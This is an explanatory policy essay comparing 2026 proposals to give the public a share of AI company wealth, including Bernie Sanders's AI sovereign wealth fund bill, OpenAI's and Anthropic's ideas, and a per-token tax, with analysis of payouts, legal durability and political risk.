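Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious American proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. According to his summary, AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half their stock. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, enough for more than $1,000 per person.

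The sum is correct, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or slightly over $1,000 for each American. But that would leave nothing for health care, education and housing, which Sanders also wants to fund from the payout. The fund may also not have that much cash. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares and would rely on the companies' dividends, and that Sanders acknowledged many of the companies are not yet profitable. If they paid out 1 per cent of their value a year, each American would get about $200.

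*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, presents Norway and Alaska as precedents, and the summary cites Alaska's $1,000 dividend of 2025. Under the state's formula, it would have been about $3,800. The AI dividend could shrink in the same way, because the bill only authorises yearly appropriations, and Congress could vote for a smaller one or none. Alaska's constitution at least protects its fund's principal, but the AI fund would rest on an ordinary federal law, which a later Congress and president could change in order to sell the shares.

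Americans would not have a strong legal claim to an AI dividend. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that ended the Social Security pension of a man whom the government had deported for past membership of the Communist Party. The court held that his 19 years of contributions gave him no property right to the pension, and recipients of an AI dividend would have made no contributions.

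Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from a list Congress supplies, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Sanders hopes they would block decisions that hurt the public. The bill forbids coordination across the industry, but American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that representatives with the same goals on every company's board could make it happen anyway.

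People also disagree about whether the public has any right to the money. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the industries that pay for funds like Norway's and Alaska's. One important difference is that those governments already controlled the oil, while AI companies belong to their shareholders. Sanders replies that companies trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge, so AI is partly a public resource too.

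OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund is vaguer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) dates the proposal to 6 April. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could pay its returns directly to citizens, but governments and AI companies would have to work out how to finance it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a public stake of about 5 per cent to the Trump administration, according to a press report quoted in *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave that much, and the fund paid out at the same rate, each American would receive about $100 a year. Altman and Sanders met, but The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026) reports that they remained far apart on the size of the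 stake.

AI companies may have their own reasons for offering the public a stake. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that they want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Like an oil state, a government that owned part of the industry on voters' behalf would have a reason to keep the industry's profits high, even when safety or competition called for lower ones.

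Roll Call reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding long-term income support with taxes on AI companies or capital gains, or else giving everyone a "universal capital account". An account in a person's own name would probably be the hardest of these to take back. Congress could stop making deposits, but the US constitution requires the government to compensate people for private property it takes. Nauru's landowners recovered money from a bankrupt trust because they had personal claims on it. But people can sell what they own, and someone who had spent the account would depend on the state as much as before.

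The tax proposed in *Position* is the only one of these plans designed to raise money for countries without AI companies. Governments would tax AI use by the token, the small unit of text that developers charge for. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that sold $1 of tokens would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer was. Cloud computing firms would check the token count. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so it would raise less if people lost their incomes and bought less.

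| Proposal | What people would get | Who could end or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Up to about $1,000 a year | Congress, by repealing the law or appropriating less |
| A 5 per cent stake | About $100 a year, if all the companies joined | Depends on terms that nobody has published |
| Income support from taxes | Not specified | Congress |
| Capital accounts | Assets in their own names | Congress could stop deposits, but not easily take back assets |
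| Token tax | Revenue for their government | Their own parliament, perhaps under foreign pressure |

Foreign pressure is a serious risk to the token tax, and its proposers discuss whether AI superpowers could veto it. Canada had a comparable tax on large digital companies, most of them American. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due.

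Sanders's bill has made little progress and will expire in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. But a public stake in AI has support in both parties. Trump said in June that the public could become "a partner" in AI, and Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership* reports that Vice-President JD Vance confirmed his support. These plans would all pay Americans. Sanders bases the public's claim on the collective knowledge of humanity, but his fund would pay nothing to the foreigners who produced much of it.
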